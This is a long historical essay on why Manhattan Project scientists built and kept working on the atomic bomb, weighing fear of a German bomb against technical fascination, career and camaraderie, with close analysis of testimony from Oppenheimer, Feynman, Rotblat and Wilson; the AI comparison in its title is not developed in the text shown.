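# Technical fascination or fear of a rival: what kept weapons scientists at work, and what keeps AI researchers

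## The two explanations and how to test them

During the Second World War the United States built the first nuclear weapons in a secret programme, the Manhattan Project. Its scientists designed the bombs at Los Alamos, a laboratory in New Mexico under the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. Asked afterwards why they had done it, they usually said that German physicists might have built the bomb first. Cold War weapons scientists said much the same about the Soviet Union, and researchers who build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) now say it about competing companies and countries. Some historians, and some of the scientists themselves, have doubted this explanation. They think most people kept working because of the appeal of the problem, a career and good colleagues, and used the enemy as a justification.

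The dispute between the two explanations concerns only the small part of the Manhattan Project's workforce who knew they were building a bomb and could have done something else. By some estimates more than 600,000 people worked on the project, and the vast majority did not know what it was for, according to *Spotlight*, an article by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History on why they joined. A reactor operator who came to the plutonium plant at Hanford for the wages was not trying to beat a rival to the bomb. Murray Peshkin, one of about ten Cornell physics undergraduates whom the army was about to call up, was not either, by his own account. He told the museum that Los Alamos did not need him and that his professors were really trying to keep their students from dying in the infantry.

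### Fear of a rival

Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission, the splitting of the uranium atom, at the end of 1938, and scientific journals published the news within weeks, so both sides started with the same knowledge. In a 1981 BBC interview, later printed in *The Pleasure of Finding Things Out*, Richard Feynman recalled that as a doctoral student at Princeton he knew of nothing to suggest that the Germans could not do whatever the Americans could. This reasoning is the core of the threat explanation, which requires only that competent people believed the Germans might be close to a bomb, whether or not they were.

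Fear of a rival is most convincing as an explanation for people who were not attracted to the work. Feynman did not want to interrupt his research, which he called his life's desire, for what he considered an odd job. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team, found the idea of the weapon abhorrent and wanted one only to deter Hitler from using his. Even Oppenheimer gave this explanation some support in a speech to the Los Alamos scientists on 2 November 1945, which the laboratory has published as Oppenheimer's *Farewell, Los Alamos* (2023). He said that the bomb contained no revolutionary ideas and that none of them had learned very much, in a deep sense, from making it. If he was right, a theoretical physicist in 1943 who cared only about physics had better problems to work on.

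Albert Einstein made the claim in its purest form. In 1939 he signed a letter urging President Roosevelt to look into atomic weapons, and in 1947 he told *Newsweek* that he would have done nothing if he had known the Germans would fail to build one. (The American Museum of Natural History's *The Manhattan Project* and Time magazine word the remark differently, but the sense is the same.) Einstein never worked on the bomb, so he had no interesting technical problem to draw him in. His case therefore isolates fear rather well, but it is a poor guide to the people who did work on the bomb.

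### The pull of the problem

Oppenheimer's speech also contains the opposite explanation. He went through the reasons people had given for joining: the enemy, curiosity, a sense of adventure, and the political argument that the world ought to know what was possible. He thought most of them had some validity, but he said the real reason was an "organic necessity", because a scientist cannot stop such a thing. His better-known 1954 remark about what is "technically sweet" follows the same line of thought.

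Freeman Dyson, a theoretical physicist who had no part in the wartime project, put it more strongly in the 1981 film *The Day After Trinity*. He called nuclear weapons "irresistible if you come to them as a scientist" (as reproduced in the quotation collection WIST) and added that he had felt this himself. He described a feeling of power, of having the energy of the stars at hand. This partly answers the objection that the bomb held little new physics, because the attraction may have lain in making the thing work.

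Solly Zuckerman, a former chief scientific adviser to the British government, extended the argument from individuals to the whole arms race. In a 1987 interview, summarised in the archive of the Boston broadcaster GBH, he argued that weapons scientists drive the race because political and military leaders would have nothing to act on without their work. His example was research on nuclear-powered lasers at the Livermore laboratory in California, which he believed had led the physicist Edward Teller to approach President Reagan, and so to the missile-defence programme of the 1980s. Zuckerman (1981), in *Britain and the bomb*, had already quoted Harold Macmillan's observation that politicians have to run hard to catch up with the scientists. This supports the argument less than it seems to, because scientists may press a new weapon on a government out of either delight in it or dread of the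 other side, and politicians would lag behind them in both cases.

The strictest form of the fascination explanation is that the same people, given a laboratory, a budget, able colleagues and an unsolved problem, would have done the same work with no German programme to fear. The German threat led the government to fund the work and eased the scientists' consciences, but it need not have motivated them.

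Many scientists took neither side. Victor Weisskopf, a physicist who had fled Europe and worked at Los Alamos, gave both motives in one sentence of *The Los Alamos years* (Weisskopf, 1967). He recalled that a threat hung over him and his colleagues, and that there was "no doubt" the challenge of handling nuclear phenomena on a large scale attracted them too. Perhaps either motive was enough, so that a physicist with no fear of Germany would still have come for the challenge, and one who found the work dull would still have come because of the threat. Or perhaps he needed both, and would have stayed at his university if he had only one. Weisskopf's sentence fits both readings, and the difference between them matters a good deal for any test.

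### Joining and staying

Feynman is the clearest case of a person who joined for one reason and stayed for another. He joined reluctantly, because of the danger from Germany. When Germany surrendered, it did not occur to him to reconsider. He had started on a project, everyone was working hard together, and he kept trying to make it succeed. He later called this immoral and faulted himself for forgetting why he had joined.

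The threat explanation can therefore be true of a man's arrival in 1943 and false of his presence in June 1945. Conversely, a student who came out of curiosity might learn enough about the weapon to fear who else could have it. Time also adds reasons to stay, such as friends on the site and a half-finished calculation. It raises the exit cost, meaning whatever a person loses by leaving, including pay, career, standing, friends, and sometimes legal safety. But people can also be a reason to join. Robert Christy, a former student of Oppenheimer's, said that he would have followed him more or less to the ends of the earth.

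Rotblat left Los Alamos at the end of 1944. In *Leaving the bomb project* (1985), he reported why other scientists had stayed, even though he judged that they too had joined mainly because of the danger from Germany. The most common reason they gave him was curiosity about whether the calculations would prove correct. Others thought the bomb would save American lives in the war against Japan, and still others agreed with him but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought that these scientists were a minority and that most of their colleagues had no moral scruples about the work.

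Robert Wilson, who led the research division at Los Alamos, remembered a meeting in early 1945 at which about twenty people asked why they should go on when the war in Europe was nearly won. Their new reason was that the United Nations was about to form, and it seemed better for its founders to know about the bomb. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Robert R. Wilson's Interview*, recorded in 1982, he called this reason a "rationalization".

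### A working motive and a later justification

A working motive is a reason without which the person would not have joined, or would have left. A later justification is a reason a person gives for work they would have done without it. Both definitions depend on a counterfactual, such as whether a scientist would have left if the threat had disappeared, or if the problem had become dull.

The right test of a physicist's motives is whether they would have kept working if the enemy had disappeared but the laboratory, salary, colleagues and unsolved problem had stayed the same. Without a German threat in 1939, there might have been no Manhattan Project for even the most curious physicist to work on. That makes fear a cause of the project, which hardly anyone disputes, but it doesn't show what motivated each physicist who worked on it.

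The mixed view causes a further difficulty. Fear alone might have been enough to keep a physicist at work, and so might curiosity alone. She would then stay if the threat disappeared, because the problem interested her, and also if the problem became dull, because of the threat. By the simple test, neither fear nor curiosity counts as a working motive, which is absurd, since she plainly had reasons to stay. The remedy is to remove both together. If she then leaves, the pair was her working motive. A physicist who needed both would leave if either one were removed. So a scientist who stays after the threat has gone shows that fear was not indispensable to him at that time. His staying doesn't show that fear alone would have been too weak to keep him there, or why he came.

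Substitute threats are another complication, because if any new enemy can replace the old one, no outcome could disprove the threat explanation. It helps to check when the new threat was first cited. According to Rotblat, General Leslie Groves, the army officer in charge of the project, said over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. If Rotblat remembered correctly, Groves had a second enemy in mind well before Germany was beaten, so the end of the German danger would not have tested his motive. The people at Wilson's meeting looked for a new reason after the old one had lapsed, as one would expect of a justification.

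### Why a stated reason proves little

Oppenheimer warned his audience in 1945 that what people say about their motives may not be adequate, and admitted that he had probably given every reason on his list himself at some point. Psychologists' experiments on self-report support his warning. But stated motives would be hard to interpret even if everyone were honest and understood themselves fairly well. In wartime, fear of the enemy was a true, respectable and easily understood reason to work on a weapon, and both people who had joined out of fear and people who had joined for the physics gave it as a reason.

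A scientist's statement that he joined because of the enemy is weak evidence that he did, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that 50 of 100 scientists would not have joined without the German threat, and the other 50 would have joined anyway because the problem interested them. Asked for their reason, 48 of the first group and 40 of the second name the enemy. Of these 88 scientists, 48, or 55 per cent, joined out of fear, compared with 50 per cent of all the scientists. The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the rates at which the two groups name the enemy. Here the rates are 96 and 80 per cent, a ratio of 1.2 to 1, which barely changes the odds.

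The 12 who did not name the enemy are more informative. If they all named curiosity, 10 of them, or 83 per cent, belong to the curious group. An unflattering admission is stronger evidence than a respectable answer, but which answers are respectable depends on the audience. Oppenheimer was speaking to fellow scientists after a victory, so he risked little by telling them that curiosity had been a rightful motive.

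Suppose the German threat then disappears. Of the 50 scientists who joined out of fear, 25 leave and the rest stay because they have found other reasons to. One of the curious scientists also leaves. Then 96 per cent of the 26 leavers had joined out of fear, compared with 34 per cent of the 74 who stay. Leaving is therefore strong evidence that a person joined out of fear, while staying is at best moderate evidence that they joined out of curiosity. These results depend on the invented rates. A reader who thinks that curious scientists seldom gave the enemy as their reason can replace the 40 in the example with a lower number. If it is 10, a scientist who names the enemy has an 83 per cent chance of having joined out of fear.

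Asking people the counterfactual question directly does not solve the problem, because their answer is another self-report. Einstein made his remark to *Newsweek* two years after Hiroshima, when he had good reason to wish he had not signed the letter to Roosevelt. Records from the time can mislead too. When Rotblat left Los Alamos, the security chief insisted that he tell nobody why, and they agreed he would say he was worried about his wife in Poland. A historian who had only that explanation would conclude that Rotblat left for family reasons, though his is the best-known departure over conscience.

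### What each motive predicts

Conduct is better evidence, provided that the motives predict different conduct. The table takes each of four motives as if it worked alone.

| Motive | When the threat fades | When the problem is solved | When colleagues leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | Leaves, unless a substitute threat is at hand | Stays for as long as the rival is dangerous | Stays for as long as the rival is dangerous |
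| Fascination | Stays | Leaves, or turns to a harder problem | Stays while the problem is open |
| Career | Stays while posts and money last | Stays if success brings advancement, otherwise looks elsewhere | Follows the good posts |
| Camaraderie | Stays with the group | Stays with the group | Leaves soon after |

The column on the fading threat only separates fear from the other three motives. A physicist who stayed on in the spring of 1945 may have loved the problem, wanted a professorship or liked his friends. To tell these apart, we need to know what he did once the bomb had worked and whether he left when his group did. Career is the hardest of the four motives to test, because its predictions change with the job market.

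One person can also fit more than one row. Herbert York joined the Manhattan Project at about 21, returned to his studies after the war, and believed he was demobilised for good. The first Soviet atomic test drew him back, and in 1952 he became the first director of the Livermore laboratory. His return fits the threat row, but in a 1988 interview (*War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Herbert York, 1988*, American Archive of Public Broadcasting) he also spoke of how interesting the wartime work had been, the eminent scientists around him, and the challenge of setting up a new laboratory in the countryside.

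### The dates

Scientists discovered fission at Christmas 1938 and published the discovery early in 1939, the historian Richard Rhodes told Voices of the Manhattan Project. *Princeton, Einstein, and the Bomb* (Moseley, 1995) recounts that physicists who feared a German weapon approached Einstein in July 1939. Los Alamos opened in the spring of 1943. In November 1944 the scientific head of the Alsos mission, the Allied team that investigated the German nuclear programme, concluded that Germany had no bomb and would not have one soon. Germany surrendered in May 1945. The Trinity test in New Mexico on 16 July showed that the American bomb worked, and in August the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and then Nagasaki. Japan surrendered within days of the second bombing.

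The period between November 1944 and July 1945 is useful for testing the two explanations because the German threat was fading or gone, at least for those who had heard the news, while the technical problem was still unsolved. Evidence from after August 1945 is harder to interpret because the problem had been solved, the war had ended and colleagues were preparing to leave, all within a few weeks.

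The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949 and gave American scientists a rival again. The United States answered with the hydrogen bomb, which was roughly a thousand times as powerful as the atomic bomb. York, in an interview with the National Security Archive, dated the first hydrogen bomb test to about 1 November 1952. The Cold War ended between the fall of the Berlin Wall in 1989 and the dissolution of the Soviet Union in December 1991, and American weapons laboratories lost the enemy they had worked against for four decades.

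## What Manhattan Project scientists said about their reasons

Most of the best-known statements by Manhattan Project scientists about their motives date from the 1970s and 1980s. The main exception is Oppenheimer's speech to the Association of Los Alamos Scientists on 2 November 1945, less than three months after Hiroshima and soon after he resigned as director. The American Institute of Physics holds a sound recording, catalogued as *Speech given at Association of Los Alamos Scientists meeting* (1945), so the wording does not depend on anyone's memory. His listeners had done the work themselves and would have noticed if his account of their motives was absurd.

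### Oppenheimer's list

Oppenheimer put the enemy first among his reasons, but he described two fears: that Germany might develop the weapon before the Allies did, and that without atomic weapons the war might be very hard to win or take an incredibly long time. A scientist who had only the first fear had no reason to stay once he learned that there was no German bomb, but the second would let him stay with a clear conscience for as long as Japan fought on. Oppenheimer added that these concerns "wore off a little" as it became clear that the war would be won anyway. He gave no date, but this is an early admission by the laboratory's former director that the threat lost some of its force while the work went on.

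He gave curiosity and a sense of adventure half a sentence each, and said people were right to feel both. He spent longer on the political hopes. Some people had argued that the world ought to know what atomic weapons could do, and that people sick of war would be unusually ready to deal with them. Others had felt that developing the weapons was least likely to end in disaster if the United States did it.

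These hopes look out of place in a list of motives for "coming into this job". In a 1982 interview with Owen Gingerich, published in transcript by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Robert Wilson recalled that Oppenheimer had made a very similar argument at the meeting in early 1945, when the group was looking for a reason to continue. Some people may have held this view from the start, but Oppenheimer may also have been attributing to them in 1943 a reason that many adopted later, while working at the site.

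In his farewell address, Oppenheimer did not list a better job or friends who were going among the reasons people came. Both would have been awkward to mention there, so their omission is little evidence of how common they were.

His own explanation, the "organic necessity", was closer to a creed than to technical fascination, the pull of a hard problem and the wish to see whether the solution works. A scientist, he said, believes that it is good to find out how the world works, and good to give mankind the greatest possible power to control it. A physicist could believe this and still find bomb design tedious. The first half of the creed is also hard to reconcile with his remark, earlier in the same speech, that the work had taught them little in any deep sense, which leaves the belief in giving mankind power as the part that fits the bomb.

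Oppenheimer's claim that the scientists could not have stopped also helped him argue against secrecy. He went on to say that scientists resisted government control because secrecy strikes at the root of what science is. Listeners who accepted the first claim were more likely to agree that governments should not silence them. The museum's introduction to its excerpts, titled *Oppenheimer's Farewell Speech*, interprets him as justifying the bomb as inevitable instead of apologising for it.

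Isidor Rabi, a physicist who won the Nobel Prize in 1944, turned down Oppenheimer's offer to make him associate director of Los Alamos, so it is false that every scientist said yes. *Thoughts on Making the Bomb* (Lamperti, 2012) collects his reasons. He was working on radar at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and thought the Allies could lose the war without enough of it. His wife did not want to move, and he had hated bombing since he saw photographs of a Japanese raid on a suburb of Shanghai. His refusal was only partial, because he did visit Los Alamos and advise there.

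Rabi's case also poses a problem for the threat explanation. He feared a German victory as much as anyone, and that fear kept him at MIT. Robert Bacher, who left the radar laboratory for Los Alamos, had earlier said that many of his colleagues at the laboratory thought it crazy to lose people to "this fool's project". To a physicist who wanted above all to beat Germany, radar looked more likely to help. To explain why such a physicist would choose the bomb instead, we need either the narrower fear that Germany was building one or something attractive about the project itself.

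### How people joined

Glenn Seaborg, who led plutonium chemistry at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, recalled telling people he was recruiting that the work was more important than the discovery of electricity and that he would explain it when they arrived. This "almost always brought them", he said in an account reproduced by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History.

A chemist who accepted on those terms did not come because of a German bomb, unless he had guessed what the work was for. Some probably had, since journals had been reporting on fission since 1939. Seaborg offered important work, a secret and a place in his group, during a war in which most people wanted to be useful. His story is good evidence that people would come to Chicago without being told of the specific threat, but it doesn't show why they stayed after he told them.

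Leona Marshall Libby, a physicist who worked on the reactors at Chicago and Hanford, said everyone was terrified that the Germans were ahead. The project's leaders had studied with the German physicists and knew how good they were, she said, and their fear spread to the younger staff. If she was right, a recruit could come to Chicago out of curiosity and then become afraid because his superiors were. Feynman's motives came in the opposite order, with fear first and absorption in the work later.

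According to the museum, the fear was especially strong among refugees from Europe. John Shacter, an Austrian chemical engineer at the uranium plants in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, recalled working day and night to beat the Germans and learning later that they had made little progress. The threat explanation predicts this difference, because the people with most reason to fear Hitler should mention him more. But the museum's evidence is a handful of interviews, and nobody seems to have counted how often refugees and other scientists mentioned him.

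Others remembered the work with plain pleasure. John Wheeler, the leading physicist at Hanford, compared the work to the first steamship and the first locomotive, and said that choosing the site from a map of the United States had felt almost like being Columbus. Robert Christy joined the Chicago project because it was more interesting than teaching twelve hours a week at the Illinois Institute of Technology. His reason is more believable because few people would invent something so ordinary to impress an interviewer.

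Wilson's reasons were more mixed. He had been a pacifist before the war, and according to Lamperti he decided that the Allies needed the bomb first to deter Germany from using one. But he also told Gingerich that his isotope separation project at Princeton was just closing down, and that Oppenheimer was anxious to have the whole group of about twenty come to New Mexico together. The move therefore let the group's members keep their colleagues and gave them new work, though any of them could also have truthfully said afterwards that he went because of the Germans.

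Of these accounts, Joseph Rotblat's comes closest to isolating fear as a motive. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview*, recorded in 1989, he said that he first thought of a bomb in March 1939, when he found that fission releases neutrons, but put the idea aside. By August he had made rough calculations, and he showed them to his old professor in Warsaw, Ludwik Wertenstein. Wertenstein found nothing wrong with them. He would not advise Rotblat what to do, but said that he would not work on a bomb himself. Rotblat then returned to Liverpool, and Germany overran Poland within weeks. He proposed the work to James Chadwick, the head of his department, only after that.

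Rotblat could have worked on the problem for about half a year, with a cyclotron under construction down the corridor, but he did little about it until the danger became real to him. There was no bomb project he could have joined for the company or the excitement. He told his interviewer that fear of the Germans was the only reason he ever worked on the bomb. The order of events supports him, although that order comes from his own account, given fifty years later.

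### Rotblat on the people who stayed

In his 1985 article, Rotblat described the reasons his colleagues gave him for staying. The most common was curiosity, and the scientists who gave this reason felt that they should enter the debate about using the bomb only after the Trinity test at Alamogordo. Others hoped to save American lives in the war with Japan and put the question off until the war was over. Some feared for their careers. Rotblat regarded these three groups as a minority with a social conscience. He believed that most scientists were content to let others decide how their work would be used.

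Rotblat drew this impression from conversations and gave no numbers or names. He explained that he could not have asked around systematically because, once he had announced that he was leaving, he was not allowed to discuss the matter with anyone. He relied on talks before that point and on "much later ones". The early talks took place while the German danger was still open to argument, so they can hardly have dealt with why people stayed after it had ended. The most useful talks must have come later, with people who already knew about Hiroshima.

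Rotblat's later contacts may also have skewed his impression of why people stayed. He helped found the Pugwash Conferences, which from 1957 brought together scientists worried about nuclear weapons, and he wrote that he met former Los Alamos colleagues there who shared his concern. Physicists who joined a disarmament movement were probably more willing than most to tell him that they had stayed merely because they were curious. Those who had stayed to beat Japan and still thought it right had less reason to join. Curiosity may well have been the most common reason at Los Alamos, but Rotblat would have heard it most often even if it was only the second most common.

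Underwood (2009), in *Joseph Rotblat*, gives the same list of reasons. Since Underwood was paraphrasing Rotblat, this adds no second witness.

Rotblat's claim that most of the scientists were untroubled is weaker still, because people without scruples had no reason to explain themselves to him. It might be true, but a physicist who never raised the subject with him as he was leaving may have been indifferent, cautious, or convinced that the work was right, and Rotblat could not have told which.

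### Why Rotblat left

Rotblat's departure is the best evidence that the German threat motivated at least one scientist's work on the bomb, so his account of it deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. He told the story publicly only in 1985, and reluctantly. John Holdren, an editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, agreed to do him a favour on condition that he write the article. In its opening paragraphs, Rotblat warned that he had left out "all extraneous personal elements", but added that this did not make them unimportant.

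Rotblat left out his citizenship, among other things. In *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2012) describes a public session he attended where Andrew Brown, Rotblat's biographer, argued that Rotblat was pushed out of the project rather than simply leaving it, because he had refused to become British or American and General Groves did not want people carrying knowledge of the bomb all over the world after the war. Groves had let him in only after Chadwick intervened and after interviewing him personally.

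Some French scientists who had worked on the project in Canada wanted to go back to Paris and see their old chief, Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a known Communist. This caused a row between Washington and London, which gave Chadwick, the head of the British mission, a motive to simplify matters by removing its non-British members.

Rotblat remembered Chadwick's attitude differently. In the 1989 interview he said that Chadwick was unhappy about his decision, told him it would cause a great deal of unpleasantness with the Americans, and thought he should stay. The dates give Rotblat's account some support. He said the decisive news about Germany came in October 1944, and held to this when his interviewer questioned it. Wellerstein dates the trouble over the French scientists to December, and Lamperti says Rotblat left Los Alamos on 8 December. If October is right, Rotblat had decided to leave well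 before that trouble.

The October date may be wrong, however. A 2005 notice in The New York Review of Books, whose writer had corresponded with Rotblat by e-mail, traces the news to the Alsos mission's discoveries in Strasbourg, which would put it in late November at the earliest. Rotblat's memory for dates was also imperfect. He said he reached Los Alamos in January 1944, but OSTI, the US Department of Energy's office for scientific information, has him landing in New York in mid-February, and Groves's appointment book records him in Washington on 25 February. If the news came in late November, Rotblat's decision and the diplomatic row were so close together that neither can be ruled out as a cause of his departure. Even so, Brown's argument seems to explain why the authorities let Rotblat go better than why he asked to leave.

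Brown (2025), in *The physicist who fought war and cancer*, calls the circumstances of Rotblat's departure "far more complicated" than the 1985 account, "but no less noble". Brown adds that Chadwick wanted Rotblat back in Liverpool. Chadwick wrote that Rotblat had more experience with the cyclotron than anyone then in England, and a mass of information about the equipment at Los Alamos and Chicago. He wanted Rotblat, among other things, to collate the nuclear data that British scientists brought home from the project. Rotblat therefore had a senior post waiting in his old laboratory, while most of his American colleagues would have risked more by leaving.

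When Rotblat left the project, security officers had compiled a thick file describing him as a spy who planned to parachute into Soviet-held Poland. The file grew out of real visits to a woman in Santa Fe, which Chadwick had approved, and Rotblat had to show that the agents' dates were impossible. According to the notice in The New York Review of Books, the officers threatened to arrest him if he told his colleagues why he was leaving.

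Rotblat agreed to say instead that he was worried about his wife Tola in Poland, a reason he called "partly true" in 1989. Her last letter to reach him was from the winter of 1939. He had brought all his belongings to America so that he could travel straight home when the war ended. Nobody can now say how much this worry influenced him, and perhaps he could not have said either. *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013), an article in *Science and Engineering Ethics*, reports that papers in his archive contradict parts of his account of Los Alamos.

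The timing of Groves's remark about the Soviets raises a separate difficulty. Groves's biographer, Stan Norris, wrote in a comment on Wellerstein's article that Groves visited Los Alamos twice in March 1944, and that the dinner at the Chadwicks' house most likely fell between the 25th and the 29th. Rotblat left more than eight months later, which is a long time to stay if the remark had shown him that he was building a weapon against an ally.

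Rotblat's wording of Groves's remark varied too. In 1985 he wrote that Groves had called subduing the Soviets "the real purpose" of the bomb, and admitted that he might not have the exact words. In 1989 it was "one purpose". In another account, which Lamperti quotes, it was "the whole purpose", and Rotblat said that he still remembered the words. The difference matters because it would have been fairly unremarkable for a general to call this one purpose of the bomb, but not to call it the whole purpose. Brown and Wellerstein both thought the story plausible, though Wellerstein also found it a little too perfect.

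The delay matters less than it seems to, because Rotblat did not claim that the remark made him leave. He told the writer of the notice that the remark had shocked him, but that he left because of the news about Germany. In a 1998 interview with the National Security Archive, quoted beneath Wellerstein's article, he said that when he arrived and saw how enormous the American effort was, he concluded that Germany could not match it. He stayed because he could not be sure that the Germans would not find a shortcut. His conduct fits his claim that only the German threat kept him there, since he was unhappy in March, was still working in the summer, and left soon after his last doubt disappeared.

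His later career also suggests that he left because of the threat, not because he had come to abhor everything nuclear. Back in Liverpool, he worked in nuclear physics for several more years and taught people who he knew would go on to the British atomic programme. According to Brown, he decided to leave the field for medical physics after Hiroshima.

### The question that did not come up

Robert Wilson gave two accounts of 1945 that are hard to reconcile. Lamperti quotes a piece Wilson wrote for the twenty-fifth anniversary of the Trinity test, in which he wondered why Germany's defeat had not made him re-examine his part in the work. "The thought never occurred" to him, he wrote, and as far as he knew none of his friends raised the question either. Yet the meeting he described in 1982, which he had called himself, was about that question.

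The meeting probably did take place. Wilson remembered the notices he put up, how cold the building was, and Oppenheimer's warning that army intelligence would make trouble for him. Oppenheimer came anyway and dominated the discussion. The earlier statement is a memory that something did not happen, and such memories are easy to get wrong.

Both accounts could be true. The meeting took place sometime between January and April, and the group may have considered the matter settled by the surrender in May. Or they may have discussed whether the laboratory should go on without anyone asking whether he personally should go home, which is a much harder question to raise among friends.

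Lamperti also quotes Wilson as saying that he would have liked to stop, that he could not understand why he hadn't, and that stopping "was not in the air". Feynman said much the same about himself in his BBC interview. In the film *The Day After Trinity*, Frank Oppenheimer, Robert's younger brother and a physicist on the project, recalled that hatred of fascism had driven the work, yet nobody slowed down when Germany surrendered.

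The men confessed to not having reconsidered their work, though people often cite these confessions as evidence of technical fascination. In 1982 an interviewer asked Wilson whether people had raised doubts or whether it was "just too much fun". Wilson ignored the suggestion and talked about the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who had kept raising the political consequences of the bomb. A defender of the fascination explanation can reply that nobody forgets to reconsider a boring job, and that people fail to ask such questions because the work absorbs them. That is plausible for Feynman. But long hours, close friends and a deadline can absorb people in dull work too, so we can't tell from the failure to reconsider whether fascination or one of these was responsible.

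In the same film, Freeman Dyson says that nuclear weapons are irresistible to a scientist. He had felt the attraction himself but could only infer that the people at Los Alamos had felt it too, so his remark is indirect evidence of their reasons.

### Regret and hindsight

The film, the interviews with Feynman and Wilson, and Rotblat's article all date from 1981 to 1985, when the public was again worried about the arms race. Interviewers wanted to know how decent people could have started it. By then everyone also knew that Germany had never built a bomb, which made a fear that was reasonable in 1942 look like a mistake or an excuse.

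How scientists later felt about their work on the bomb can distort their memories of why they did it. Libby, who said she had no regrets and little patience for "the guys who cry on shoulders", remembered being terrified of the Germans. Wilson and Feynman, who blamed themselves, remembered carrying on without thinking. The German threat helps justify the work, so people who defend it have a reason to emphasize that fear, while those who repent may find it more honest to confess to something worse. With so few witnesses, we can't tell whether their memories shaped their judgments or the reverse.

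The scientists did not make up the attraction of the work out of guilt, though. Oppenheimer spoke up for curiosity and adventure in a 1945 speech that was not an apology, and Christy and Wheeler remembered enjoying themselves without presenting it as a confession. But guilt may have led some scientists to describe curiosity as their real reason rather than one of several.

Rotblat regretted his part as much as anyone did, but he never said that curiosity had drawn him in. He said he had acted out of fear, while he explained other people's conduct by curiosity, career and indifference. He may have been right about himself and them. But most people judge their own motives more kindly than other people's, and fear of Hitler was the most sympathetic motive for working at Los Alamos in 1944.

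## What the scientists did when the German threat faded, 1944 to 1946

The end of the German threat was close to a natural experiment, because the scientists at Los Alamos lost their rival while most other things about their work stayed the same. If fear of Germany was keeping them at work, some should have left. The experiment was imperfect, though, because the news about Germany spread slowly and the United States was still at war with Japan.

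### Who knew, and when

American scientists feared a German bomb most in the middle of 1942. On 22 June Arthur Compton, who directed the Metallurgical Laboratory (Met Lab) in Chicago, warned Vannevar Bush, the head of wartime research, that the Germans might be dropping atomic bombs on the United States in 1943, a year before the American bombs were due. Compton had seen no intelligence about German work and assumed that the Germans knew as much as the Americans did. He seems to have meant the warning, though it also helped him argue for speeding up his own programme. At about the same time, the Germans decided that a bomb would take too much effort and stopped treating it as urgent.

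By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German programme was making no real progress toward a bomb. The British had a spy inside Germany, the chemist Paul Rosbaud. They could easily follow the movements of Werner Heisenberg, the leading German physicist, and they saw no sign of the factories that a bomb would need. They passed their conclusion on to the Manhattan Project's intelligence officers, but General Groves did not accept it as final. In January 1944 he wrote to the British field marshal John Dill that somebody would first have to explain away both the German scientists' early interest in the problem and the reports that Germany had enough raw material.

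Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, told a few members of Congress in February 1944 that the United States was probably in a race with the enemy. In June he told some of them that it had been in a serious race at the beginning. He was now using the German danger to defend what the project had already done. In late November, Samuel Goudsmit of the Alsos mission reported to Groves that Germany had no atomic bomb and was unlikely to have one in a reasonable time. Even Goudsmit wanted confirmation, and he and Groves became certain only in the spring of 1945, when the Allies had captured the German scientists and their materials.

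All these assessments passed between officials, and it is harder to establish what the scientists knew. In *“Always” the target?*, Makhijani (1995) asked several of them about it fifty years later. Hans Bethe, who had led the Theoretical Division at Los Alamos, said he had believed that Germany was the first target until it surrendered, and Glenn Seaborg remembered much the same. David Hawkins, Oppenheimer's assistant and the laboratory's historian, recalled no discussion of targets among the scientists until well into 1945.

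These memories concern where the bomb would fall, not whether Germany was building one. Time's *The Bomb That Didn't Drop* reports Groves's later claim that on 30 December 1944, a month after Goudsmit's report, President Roosevelt was willing to use the bomb to make Germany surrender. So a physicist who knew there was no German bomb could still have thought he was working against Germany, because the war in Europe might drag on.

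The planners had considered Japan as early as May 1943, when the committee overseeing the project favoured dropping the first bomb on the Japanese fleet at Truk, in the Pacific, partly because the Japanese were less likely than the Germans to learn from a bomb that failed to explode. Bethe was amazed when Makhijani told him this. Makhijani asks how many scientists would have quit in 1943 if they had known, and says the question can't be answered from the historical record.

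After Germany surrendered on 8 May 1945, everyone at Los Alamos knew that it could not use a bomb and that Japan was the only remaining enemy. Not knowing whether Germany could still use a bomb may explain why hardly anyone quit in December 1944, but not why the scientists were still there in June.

### The missing departures

Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left Los Alamos because the German danger had passed, and the others worked harder. *Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb* (Byers, 2002) describes a rush to assemble the bombs, during which few people at the laboratory questioned whether to continue. The effort peaked in the three months between the German surrender and the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

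On 27 March 1945 Groves and the Under Secretary of War agreed that Germany's defeat would remove "the race element" but not the need to go ahead. The Under Secretary had asked whether anyone was flinching from using the bomb. According to Groves's record of the conversation, which Byers quotes, he replied that he had heard no rumours of it, and that flinching would make a "complete mess" of everything, including the reputations of everyone who had authorised the work.

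Four weeks later, Groves (1945), in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*, wrote that the purpose of the bomb was to win the war sooner, saving American lives, and to keep the United States ahead in atomic weapons. He had attended the meeting about Truk two years before, so he did not invent these purposes at the last minute to replace the German threat. Japan was a newer reason for many of the scientists. Rotblat told Makhijani that they had never worried about a Japanese bomb and had never thought of using theirs against Japan.

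Officials also had a political motive that the scientists mostly lacked. James Byrnes, who ran the Office of War Mobilization, warned Roosevelt in March 1945 that Congress would investigate the project relentlessly if it failed. A War Department official joked that if it succeeded there would be no investigation, and if it failed Congress would investigate nothing else. This explains why the government kept paying for the work and why nobody in authority was going to suggest that the scientists stop, but it doesn't otherwise explain why scientists with no reputation to lose in Washington kept working.

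People did quit other parts of the Manhattan Project. Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, gives turnover figures from a once-secret personnel report. An average of 20 per cent of construction workers at Hanford left or lost their jobs each month, with three resignations for every dismissal. Common reasons were illness, another job and poor working conditions. Among operators of the Oak Ridge plants, monthly turnover was 6.6 per cent, with 1.3 resignations for every dismissal, so about 3.7 per cent resigned each month. At that rate, roughly 20 of every 100 operators would have quit within six months.

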